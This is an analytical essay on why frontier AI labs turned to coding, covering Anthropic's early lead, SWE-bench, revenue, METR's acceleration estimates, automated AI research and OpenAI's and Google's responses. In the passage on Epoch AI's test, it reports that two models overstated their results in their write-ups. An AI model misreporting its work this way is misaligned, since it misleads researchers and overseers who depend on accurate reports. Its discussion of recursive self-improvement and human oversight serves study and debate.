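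OpenAI's February 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, called the model the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff had used early versions to debug the training, manage the release and diagnose test results. This was useful engineering help, but people still set the tasks.

Anthropic's statements became more frequent in 2026. In May, Clark gave an over 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The June essay includes a timeline of how the company builds its models, from chatbots through coding agents to an undated final stage, "Closing the loop", in which agents build and train models themselves.

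Mowshowitz uses the same phrase in discussing the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. In his reading, "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is his paraphrase of a long filing in which he thinks Anthropic also plays down the danger.

Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer took a more cautious line in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) wrote that given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The two positions are compatible if people supervise the loop, but they are in some tension, because supervision takes time and a company racing its rivals has a reason to reduce it.

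### Stated aims and actual budgets

These statements show what the labs told the public and investors they were working towards. Evidence that this aim shaped their budgets would include a lab giving up sales for the sake of its own research, or training models in skills that few customers need.

There is a little evidence that labs devoted computing power to having AI do AI research. Anthropic's staff used Claude heavily, which took computing power the company might otherwise have sold, although some of that use was for products rather than research. Altman specified an amount of computing power for OpenAI's first target, but he was announcing a plan, not reporting what the company had already used.

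Anthropic also gives every model it releases the same test, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Few customers train AI models, so the result mostly matters for Anthropic's own research. But the test costs little to run, and a company worried about self-improving AI would want to run it even if it didn't want to speed up its research.

None of the labs' published figures separates spending on coding for research from spending on coding for customers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* began to report how the company allocates computing power, but the breakdown is between AI development and safety research. Separating research spending from customer spending might be impossible even with full access to a lab's accounts. A training environment in which a model repairs an open-source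 project, for example, makes the model more useful to both a bank's programmers and the lab's own researchers.

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that outsiders' evidence about the automation of AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### Why research speeds up less than coding

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and 40 of them go on writing code. If a model makes coding ten times faster, those 40 hours shrink to 4, while the other 60 stay the same. The project now takes 64 hours, so research goes 100 ÷ 64 = 1.56 times faster. In general, if coding takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster:

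**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With the same starting point of 40 hours of coding and 60 hours of everything else, it gives these results:

| Coding | Everything else | Hours for the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 64 | 1.56 |
| 100 times faster | Unchanged | 60.4 | 1.66 |
| Instant | Unchanged | 60 | 1.67 |
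| 10 times faster | Twice as fast | 34 | 2.94 |

Once coding is ten times faster, speeding it up further barely speeds up research, whereas doubling the speed of all the other research work nearly doubles the overall pace. A lab that wanted to automate research would therefore have a strong reason to improve coding at first, and a weaker one as coding took up less of its researchers' time.

As agents produced more code at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck, so the company added an automated Claude reviewer. When staff ran it on past changes, they found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website and missed the rest.

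Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they do more of whatever has become faster to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes shouldn't be counted as saving four years of labour, but they did reduce errors, a benefit that Amdahl's law leaves out.

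It also leaves out computing power. A researcher who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for the experiment to run. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the author uses a simple model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45**

Under this model, if researchers work 1.56 times as fast with the same computing power, progress is only 1.56^0.55 ≈ 1.28 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

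Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research are rough and vary widely. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent thought that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold if the staff were right. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted the fourfold gain and guessed that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough to double overall progress.

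Choosing experiments and judging their results may be harder to speed up than either coding or computing. Anthropic tried to measure how well its models make such choices, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Staff showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

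The researcher had chosen badly in all 129 cases. In another 127, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model preferred in 64% of the bad cases and 20% of the good ones would beat the researcher about 42% of the time. Such a model could give useful second opinions, but a lab that let it run the research alone would get somewhat worse decisions.

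### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported in its prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In May, the company had said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code's first preview in February 2025.

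The amount of code grew even more. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the prospectus put the figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but together they imply that output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months. Anthropic's research clearly did not speed up fivefold in that time, so lines of code had become almost useless as a measure of progress.

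A likely reason is that people ask for more code when it takes so little effort. In an earlier post, Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have very little value.

In September, Anthropic published a measure meant to capture the work itself. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes the method:

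1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated each one on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leadership, to full autonomy.

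No task reached full autonomy, but more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above.

An obvious weakness of the figure is that Claude was grading Claude's work. The figure also depends on the threshold for counting work as led by AI. If much of the work in February was just below that threshold, a moderately better model could have pushed a lot of it over at once, and the figure would have risen by much more than Claude's usefulness did. Claude could also lead 26% of the work but produce less than 26% of the progress, if the most valuable decisions were in the other 74%.

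Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

### What happens when AI runs the project

Agents do very well when they can measure their own success. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made Anthropic's small training program run about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speedups in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the program was to begin with. But the test stayed the same, so the increase shows that the models improved a lot.

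In April 2026 Anthropic also published an experiment in which agents ran an entire AI safety project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

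The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the question and defined the score. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. This is a familiar problem, since a method optimised for a score can do extremely well on the test but be much less useful elsewhere.

Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026), testing whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

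Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which is a serious fault in a researcher because other people use those results to decide what to build on. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Epoch AI's comparison is demanding because the models had to match an idea that had worked, and human researchers try many that fail. A typical human researcher given the same budget might also have fallen well short. But labs would need AI to find ideas like that one if they wanted it to replace their best researchers.

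*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions from two research projects whose results were still unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers from published papers, and the people best placed to judge the work were available. The agents did all the engineering on both questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

Two questions are too few to give a success rate, and the study dates from July 2026, before the newest models. Still, it is a fairly direct test of the distinction Favaro and Clark draw between engineering and research. Agents could do the engineering but did not produce research that the experts would accept. Together with Epoch AI's results, this suggests that good coding removed one large obstacle to automated research and left the harder one mostly in place.

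### Whether AI progress sped up

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, conducted the most thorough outside study of one lab's progress. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

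The estimate is quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. The estimate also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers that software can grade. If Anthropic's models improved less at messier work, the company's overall progress sped up by less than the estimate suggests.

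METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, so most of the benefit from AI seems to have arrived in 2026, well after Anthropic and OpenAI committed to coding agents.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. Tadepalli objects that computing power for experiments matters too. When AI makes researchers faster, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both research labour and computing power doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. When Tadepalli accounts for the extra computing power, AI's share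 of the acceleration falls below half.

Tadepalli's point matters to a lab deciding where to spend money, because better coding agents produce much of their benefit only if the lab also pays for more experiments. AI may still have been an indirect cause, if the lab bought the extra computing power because AI had made it worth having.

Other observers found less acceleration. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment.

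Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term in the looser sense of AI helping to build its successors. Both accounts could be true if AI had contributed substantially to gains that continued at the usual rate, or if something had changed since October. But the October account is better evidence because it rested on measurements rather than an executive's description.

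### Whether the aim is a story for investors

Sceptics can point out that Anthropic wrote its 2023 document for investors and that, as Fortune (2026) noted, it issued its June 2026 warning about self-improving AI while preparing to go public. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments benefits if investors believe its product will soon help build a much better one. On this reading, the labs concentrated on coding because customers paid for it, and talk of automated research made the same business sound more valuable.

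The best reply to the charge that labs invented a story about self-improving AI is that outsiders found a real acceleration when they looked. According to Chan and Huamani, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. A company inventing such a story would have little reason to understate the acceleration.

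Anthropic had a motive to sound ambitious in a prospectus but cautious in a risk report, and readers should allow for that in both. It had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research, so admitting to faster progress could mean admitting that it had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

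METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact anything that was not public and had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. One would expect this if the methods worked, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking much of the case.

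Investors may not have needed to assume that Claude would build its successor, because revenue from existing customers already gave them plenty to discuss. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) collected reactions to the prospectus from investors and analysts, who focused on rapid growth, profit margins and the size of the computing commitments.

The aim of automating AI research can be both sincere and useful for raising money. OpenAI set dated targets that it could publicly miss, Anthropic's staff used Claude heavily in their own work, and METR found signs that this use had begun to help. This makes it hard to dismiss automated research as a slogan. Showing that the aim changed what the labs did is harder, because their best customers were also paying for the same coding skill.

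## The case that one early lead was copied

Tests, revenue, fast adoption and the hope of automating research would each have drawn any lab towards coding eventually. The fifth explanation depends instead on a particular sequence of events. In June 2024 Anthropic released a model that programmers happened to prefer, a public benchmark then made its lead easy to see, and rivals tried to catch up. If another lab had released a model that lawyers loved, and a good public test of legal work had existed, the labs might have spent the next two years competing over law.

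This argument can be checked against dates, because only conditions already in place by June 2024 could have caused Anthropic's early lead.

### Little to lose in the consumer market

Anthropic was a minor company in chatbots in 2024, when Sacra's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* estimated run-rate revenue of $2.9 billion for ChatGPT and $120 million for the Claude app. It put OpenAI's API business at $1.08 billion. By those estimates, OpenAI earned nearly three times as much from ChatGPT as from developers, which gave it good reason to put chat users first.

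Anthropic, by contrast, expected most of its 2024 sales to come from its API. Willison (2024) reproduced figures that CNBC broadcast that October from a document Anthropic had shown to investors. The company expected chatbot subscriptions to provide 15% of its sales that year and professional services 2%, which leaves about 83% for the API. Most of the API sales went through other companies, such as Amazon's cloud business.

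A lab in that position would naturally build on any success with developers. In 2025 Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, told Lenny's Newsletter that the company was concentrating on coding, agents and the developers who already liked its models, rather than trying to beat ChatGPT with consumers. He advised other companies to make the most of what they already were. This strategy seems to have followed a success, as the copying explanation would predict.

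Anthropic did not present Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly as a coding model. It recommended the model for customer support and for coordinating multi-step work, and called it its best model yet for interpreting images such as charts. Programmers also had reasons besides its coding skill to try it. Willison noted on launch day that the model cost $3 per million input tokens, against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sacra also pointed to Anthropic's lead in long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which let developers include more examples and documents in a request.

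### Why a score is easier to chase than helpfulness

Once Anthropic was ahead, its rivals had a specific score to beat on SWE-bench. In late 2024 Anthropic gave three reasons for the benchmark's popularity. Its tasks came from real projects instead of contests or job interviews. No model had solved half of the Verified set, so there was much room to improve. It also tested whole agents, so startups that trained no models could compete. Customers who didn't know Python could still see that 49% was better than 45%, and engineers at a rival lab could run the same 500 problems after every change they made.

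General helpfulness has no such number and would be hard to sum up in a headline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the problem on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Claude had picked up a habit of starting answers with "certainly", so the company built a test to count how often it did. But a model trained not to use that word might switch to "definitely". When developers penalised long answers, models began replacing parts of programs with a note that the rest of the code went there. Anthropic had hundreds of tests of this sort but still relied on staff, paid contractors and trial releases to find out what a model was like to use.

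A single score can also make a small lead look more solid than it is. If the 500 problems are treated as a random sample of similar repairs, the standard error of a score *p* is:

**√(p × (1 − p) ÷ 500)**

The error expected from the choice of problems alone is about 2.2 percentage points for a score of 49%, and about 3.2 points for the difference between two unrelated scores near that level. Anthropic's four-point lead in October 2024 was only about 1.3 times that second figure. The real error was probably smaller, because both systems attempted the same problems. Announcements rarely mention this kind of error.

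Investors use these scores too. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its "moat", or protection from competitors, citing Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But this lead did not guarantee that customers enjoyed using the model. When Mowshowitz explained Anthropic's difficult third quarter, he listed Opus 4.8 among the models that people had disliked.

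SWE-bench Verified was released in August 2024, too late to explain why programmers first took to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic could use it to advertise a lead it already had, and rivals could use it as a target.

### What Anthropic's staff have said about the model

Anthropic has not published how it trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), which Anthropic extended to the new model on launch day, mainly covers test results and safety. Outsiders do not know which coding tasks the company used in training, how it rewarded the model or how much of the effort went into code.

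When Lex Fridman asked Amodei what had made the model better at programming, Amodei said the improvement was "across the board", in pre-training (learning from a large body of text), post-training (the training that follows) and the company's evaluations. He said Anthropic's models had gone from solving about 3% of tasks to about 50% on internal tests similar to SWE-bench. He also recalled that a few very strong engineers at Anthropic had found every earlier coding model, from any company, useless for their own work, and that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first to save them hours.

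"Across the board" could mean that the model got better at everything, including code, which would fit the copying explanation. It could also mean that staff had worked on code at every stage, which would suggest a plan.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* gives the upgraded version the same April 2024 knowledge cutoff as the original. This is weak evidence that Anthropic kept most of the original pre-training and improved the model after that stage, when reinforcement learning normally takes place. But the company could also have added more text from before April, and the evidence concerns the October model, not the June one.

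Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who previously worked on Google's Gemini, discussed the period in The MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025). According to its summary, the episode explains why reinforcement learning on language models "suddenly started working in 2024". The year fits the idea that training on tests helped Anthropic, but the summary is about language models in general and doesn't mention Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

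Later accounts make the focus on coding sound more deliberate. In 2025 Amodei told Stripe co-founder John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint that "we focused on coding". He said many models seemed good at code but not in the ways that mattered to users, and that Anthropic had managed to make Claude good in those ways. Even so, he thought the biggest reason for the growth in coding was that programmers were close to AI developers and quick to adopt new tools, which explains Claude's sales better than its quality.

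Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that Anthropic had focused on business customers, coding and safety for some time. He said the company was unsure at first whether to build products at all, but that any product had to involve coding, because that would help it build better coding models and study safety.

Cherny joined in September 2024, so he is a better witness to the origins of Claude Code than to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He was also less impressed by the model than Amodei's engineers had been. In 2026, when Claude Code had been writing all of its own code for more than six months, he recalled that the best the earlier model could do was "fancy autocomplete". That seems too harsh, since its upgraded version solved nearly half of SWE-bench Verified.

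The best evidence that Anthropic meant to improve at coding comes from 2024. By launch day it had an internal test for coding agents, which a lab is unlikely to build for a skill it doesn't care about. In March it had also listed coding, with reasoning and mathematics, among the Claude 3 family's main strengths. Anthropic therefore probably got better at coding on purpose, but the scale of its success with programmers may have been accidental, since none of these accounts shows that it expected coding to become its main business. The later accounts come from people describing a strategy that had worked, and they may remember it as more planned than it was.

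### What was in place in June 2024

#### Training on test results

Researchers had published the basic methods two years earlier. AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, wrote up to a million candidate programs for each contest problem. It ran them on the problem's example tests, discarded more than 99%, grouped the rest by behavior and submitted ten. In simulated Codeforces contests, it finished around the middle of the field. AlphaCode used tests mainly after training, to choose among programs.

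CodeRL, which researchers at Salesforce published in July 2022, used tests during training. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, −0.6 if it crashed and −1 if it did not compile. A second network learned to predict these outcomes, which helped the researchers credit individual parts of a program. The model was small and solved fewer than 3% of the problems in a difficult benchmark on the first attempt.

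The method was therefore public by June 2024, although evidence that it worked at large scale was published later. Anthropic might have discovered this on its own before then. But a cheap, public method does not explain why Anthropic got ahead of DeepMind, which had built AlphaCode, or OpenAI, whose models powered GitHub Copilot. This is less of a problem for the copying explanation, under which the first lead could have been partly luck.

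#### Revenue

Amodei told Collison that Anthropic had no revenue at the start of 2023, because it had no product, and that it reached its targets of $100 million in the first year and $1 billion in the second. The company's prospectus gives much lower revenue, $41 million for 2023 and $386 million for 2024, according to a ChatGPT-written summary in *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The summary is a weak source, but its totals for 2025 and the first half of 2026 match other reports of the prospectus.

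Amodei was most likely quoting run-rates. Epoch AI lists a run-rate of $875 million on 8 January 2025. If Anthropic's 2024 revenue totaled $386 million and grew by a constant percentage each month to reach that run-rate at the end of the year, the run-rate would have been about $125 million at the start of the year and $330 million in the middle. Anthropic was therefore probably earning a little under $30 million a month from all its customers when Claude 3.5 Sonnet launched.

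Little of that can have come from the two coding tools it later depended on. GitHub Copilot did not offer Claude until October. Cursor probably had a few dozen employees at most when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, since Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, an undated page online by June 2026, describes growth from 15 to 700 people in two years.

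For the first lead, the commercial explanation therefore depends on what Anthropic expected to earn. Amodei illustrated the timing to Collison with a hypothetical lab that spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, while already spending $1 billion on the next one. A lab always has to decide what to train before customers pay for the result, but Anthropic has not disclosed what it expected from coding in early 2024.

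#### User data

On the day it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic stated that it had never used customer or user-submitted data to train its generative models. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) quoted the sentence, which no longer appears in the announcement on Anthropic's website. If the statement was true, developers' code and conversations did not help train the model, so adoption did not supply the training data for the first lead.

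Anthropic could still have learned from people in other ways. Amodei told Fridman that the company tested models with early customers before release and that hundreds of its staff tried to find faults in them. But any lab that employs programmers could do the same.

#### Automated research

In a 2023 document for investors, Anthropic predicted a lead that rivals could not close, but did not clearly give self-improving AI as the reason. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "around the beginning of 2025" he had concluded that an AI company could noticeably speed up its own research with coding models. Anthropic already had good coding models by then, and he encouraged staff to experiment with them.

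He also estimated that coding models were making the company's work perhaps 15–20% faster in February 2026. Six months earlier the figure had been about 5%, which he considered too little to matter. On those estimates the effect in June 2024 must have been close to zero, so help from AI could not have produced the first lead, though the hope of automating research may have influenced what Anthropic chose to train.

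### The five explanations compared by date

| Explanation | What it predicts about timing | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests made coding cheap to train | Labs knew the method before June 2024 | CodeRL used it in 2022; whether Anthropic used it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is unknown |
| Developers paid most | Coding revenue, or a plan to earn it, came before the model | Anthropic earned roughly $330 million a year from all customers in mid-2024; large coding revenue came later |
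| Fast adoption improved the models | Anthropic was learning from many programmers before it took the lead | It had trained on no customer data; Claude Code came out eight months later |
| Labs wanted AI to do AI research | The aim influenced training before June 2024 | The 2023 document hints at it; Amodei dates practical use to early 2025 |
| One early lead was copied | Rivals gave coding more priority after the lead became visible | Anthropic had a public lead by October 2024, but OpenAI and DeepMind had worked on code for years |

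Only training on tests was clearly available early enough to have caused the first lead, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it did. Expected revenue and the hope of automating research are possible motives, but neither explains how the company succeeded. Luck is also possible but hard to test, because almost any date would fit it.

### Starting the lead and keeping the contest going

A cause that came too late to create the early lead could still have kept companies competing on coding. Claude Code is a good example. Cherny built the first version as a side project, using an existing model, to learn how to use Anthropic's API. One of the first things it could do was tell him what music he was playing. About a fifth of the company's engineers used it on the day he released it internally, and Amodei recalled that the company decided to sell it to the public because of this rapid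 adoption. By 2025, feedback from staff and then revenue had given Anthropic reasons to continue that barely existed a year earlier.

Copying can also help explain why a contest continues, but only in combination with the other explanations. GPQA, the science test that Anthropic put first at the launch, also produces a single public percentage that any lab can advertise. Yet no lab built its most profitable products around answering graduate science questions. Rivals must have had some reason to chase the lead in coding harder than the lead in science, and paying customers and automatic tests are the obvious candidates.

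"Copied" is also too strong a word for companies that were already working on code. The public coding benchmark in Anthropic's June 2024 announcement was HumanEval, which OpenAI had published in 2021. Anthropic's success could have persuaded its rivals to spend more on work they had already begun.

When SWE-bench Verified stopped separating the best models, the labs moved to harder coding tests, so they evidently cared about coding for reasons beyond that one score. PitchBook noted that OpenAI no longer reported its SWE-bench Verified score, but still compared the two companies on SWE-Bench Pro.

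Rivalry does help explain the pace. Patel asked Amodei why the lab with the best coding model did not keep pulling ahead, if such models made research so much faster. The leading companies seemed to change places every few months. Amodei answered that the advantage had been too small to notice until recently, and that competitors were also using Anthropic's models. Both points suggest that in 2025 a lead in coding was valuable but could be overtaken, so a lab that had fallen behind had good reason to try again with its next release.

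## How OpenAI, Google and others turned to coding

The companies trying to catch Anthropic had different customers and strengths, so the circumstances in which each turned to coding help show why it did. A company that did so only after losing business to Claude probably wanted revenue, while one that spent heavily on coding and earned little from it either had another goal as well or expected the revenue to come later.

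*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 100 senior executives at big companies, conducted for the venture capital firm a16z. OpenAI's models were in regular use at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%. OpenAI led in chatbots, customer support and searching company documents, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. Google did well in most uses except coding. a16z is an investor in OpenAI, and its survey left out coding startups, which were some of Anthropic's best customers.

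### OpenAI and the "side quests"

OpenAI worked on coding for some time before making it a priority. In 2025 it released the Codex agent and agreed to buy Windsurf, the maker of an AI code editor. But Fortune (2025) reported on 11 July that the exclusivity period on OpenAI's $3 billion offer had expired. OpenAI also spent that year on the Sora video generator, the Atlas web browser, shopping features for ChatGPT and a hardware device. Altman compared this approach to "betting on a series of startups". Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI often moved computing power between teams at short notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026).

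In early December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) quoted the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, as saying it would force the company to focus as competition increased over model quality and business customers.

OpenAI turned to coding in March 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications, told a company-wide meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* quotes her from the Wall Street Journal's 16 March report, and Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) later described the same message. She added that OpenAI had to get productivity right, particularly for businesses. The Journal described the plan as focusing on coding tools and business customers. Simo had not yet told anyone to stop work. Altman and the head of research,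 Mark Chen, were still reviewing what to scale back, and staff would hear the details in the following weeks.

Simo's stated reason was Anthropic's success, which she called a "wake-up call". She said OpenAI had to regain its lead among software developers and large business customers. A few days later, she added on X that companies should put more into new bets that start to work, as Codex was doing. Both reasons are commercial, and in her reported remarks she did not mention automated AI research, although Altman had announced target dates for it five months earlier.

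OpenAI had lost ground with developers by then, but at the end of 2025 its run-rate revenue was still above $20 billion, more than twice Anthropic's, according to Huxiu. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google were taking share from OpenAI while spending on all three rose. Anthropic first appeared to pass OpenAI in business adoption in April, a month after Simo's speech, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, although the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. OpenAI changed course after losing its lead in coding but before Anthropic overtook it as a business.

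OpenAI soon cancelled Sora. Heath (2026) wrote that the company was moving resources to coding agents because they were becoming useful for much more than coding. By July, OpenAI had also cut back or closed its work on hardware and on AI for science, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese article on the departure of at least 11 senior staff since April. These cuts are better evidence of priorities than a launch announcement, because OpenAI gave something up. Sora may have been a small loss, though, since the app had stopped growing after briefly topping Apple's download chart.

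OpenAI gained ground over the summer. According to Huxiu, one data firm estimated that Claude Code's run-rate revenue was 2.4 times Codex's in early July and about 1.7 times five weeks later, though the Codex figure is a rough estimate.

### The offer of two free months

On 13 May 2026 OpenAI began offering businesses two free months of Codex if they applied within 30 days. The offer covered only developers who were not already on an OpenAI business plan, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026). If each developer's usage matched the $13 a day that Claude Code users at large companies average, the two months were worth about $550 per developer, or more than half a million dollars for a company that moved 1,000 developers.

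OpenAI also tried to make switching from Claude Code to Codex easier. A team that has used Claude Code for months builds up instruction files, connections to other programs and scripts that run automatically at certain points in a task. Codex could search a developer's computer for these, convert what it could and import up to 30 days of past sessions. If anything was left, it opened a conversation in which an AI assistant helped the developer convert it.

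Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% less than an hour after OpenAI's announcement, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Locked in a Freebie War* (2026). That left very little time to plan the change, and Anthropic had another reason to make it. It had just moved subscribers' use of outside agent tools onto a separate monthly credit, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described angry replies from users who said they were leaving for Codex. Unlike most accounts, Latent Space says that the higher limits partly made up for the unpopular credit and that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic.

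The two companies also made their offers to somewhat different customers. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) covers individual subscribers, teams and older Enterprise plans with a fixed price per seat. It excludes Enterprise customers who pay by use, so some of the large companies OpenAI was trying to attract did not benefit. Anthropic later extended the higher limits by six days, to 19 July.

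The offer supports the commercial explanation more than the one about user data. OpenAI does not train on business customers' work by default, so it was giving away computing power mainly to win customers who might pay later.

### Google buys into coding

Google began with a research lab known for its work in science, models that handled images and video well, and a cloud business to sell them through. DeepMind had built the code-writing system AlphaCode in 2022, but Google had no coding product as popular as Cursor or Claude Code.

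When OpenAI's agreement with Windsurf collapsed in July 2025, Google immediately made its own deal. It paid about $2.4 billion to license the startup's technology and hire its chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of staff, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Google took no stake, and Windsurf remained independent. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the new staff would "advance our work in agentic coding". By November 2026 Mohan was leading Antigravity, Google's tool for coding with agents, according to Schneider's *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (2026).

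The price was high for the market at the time. Menlo Ventures estimates that all the labs' own coding agents together brought in about $1 billion a year in 2025. Google paid more than twice that for a licence and at most a few dozen people. It made the deal before business spending on its API fell.

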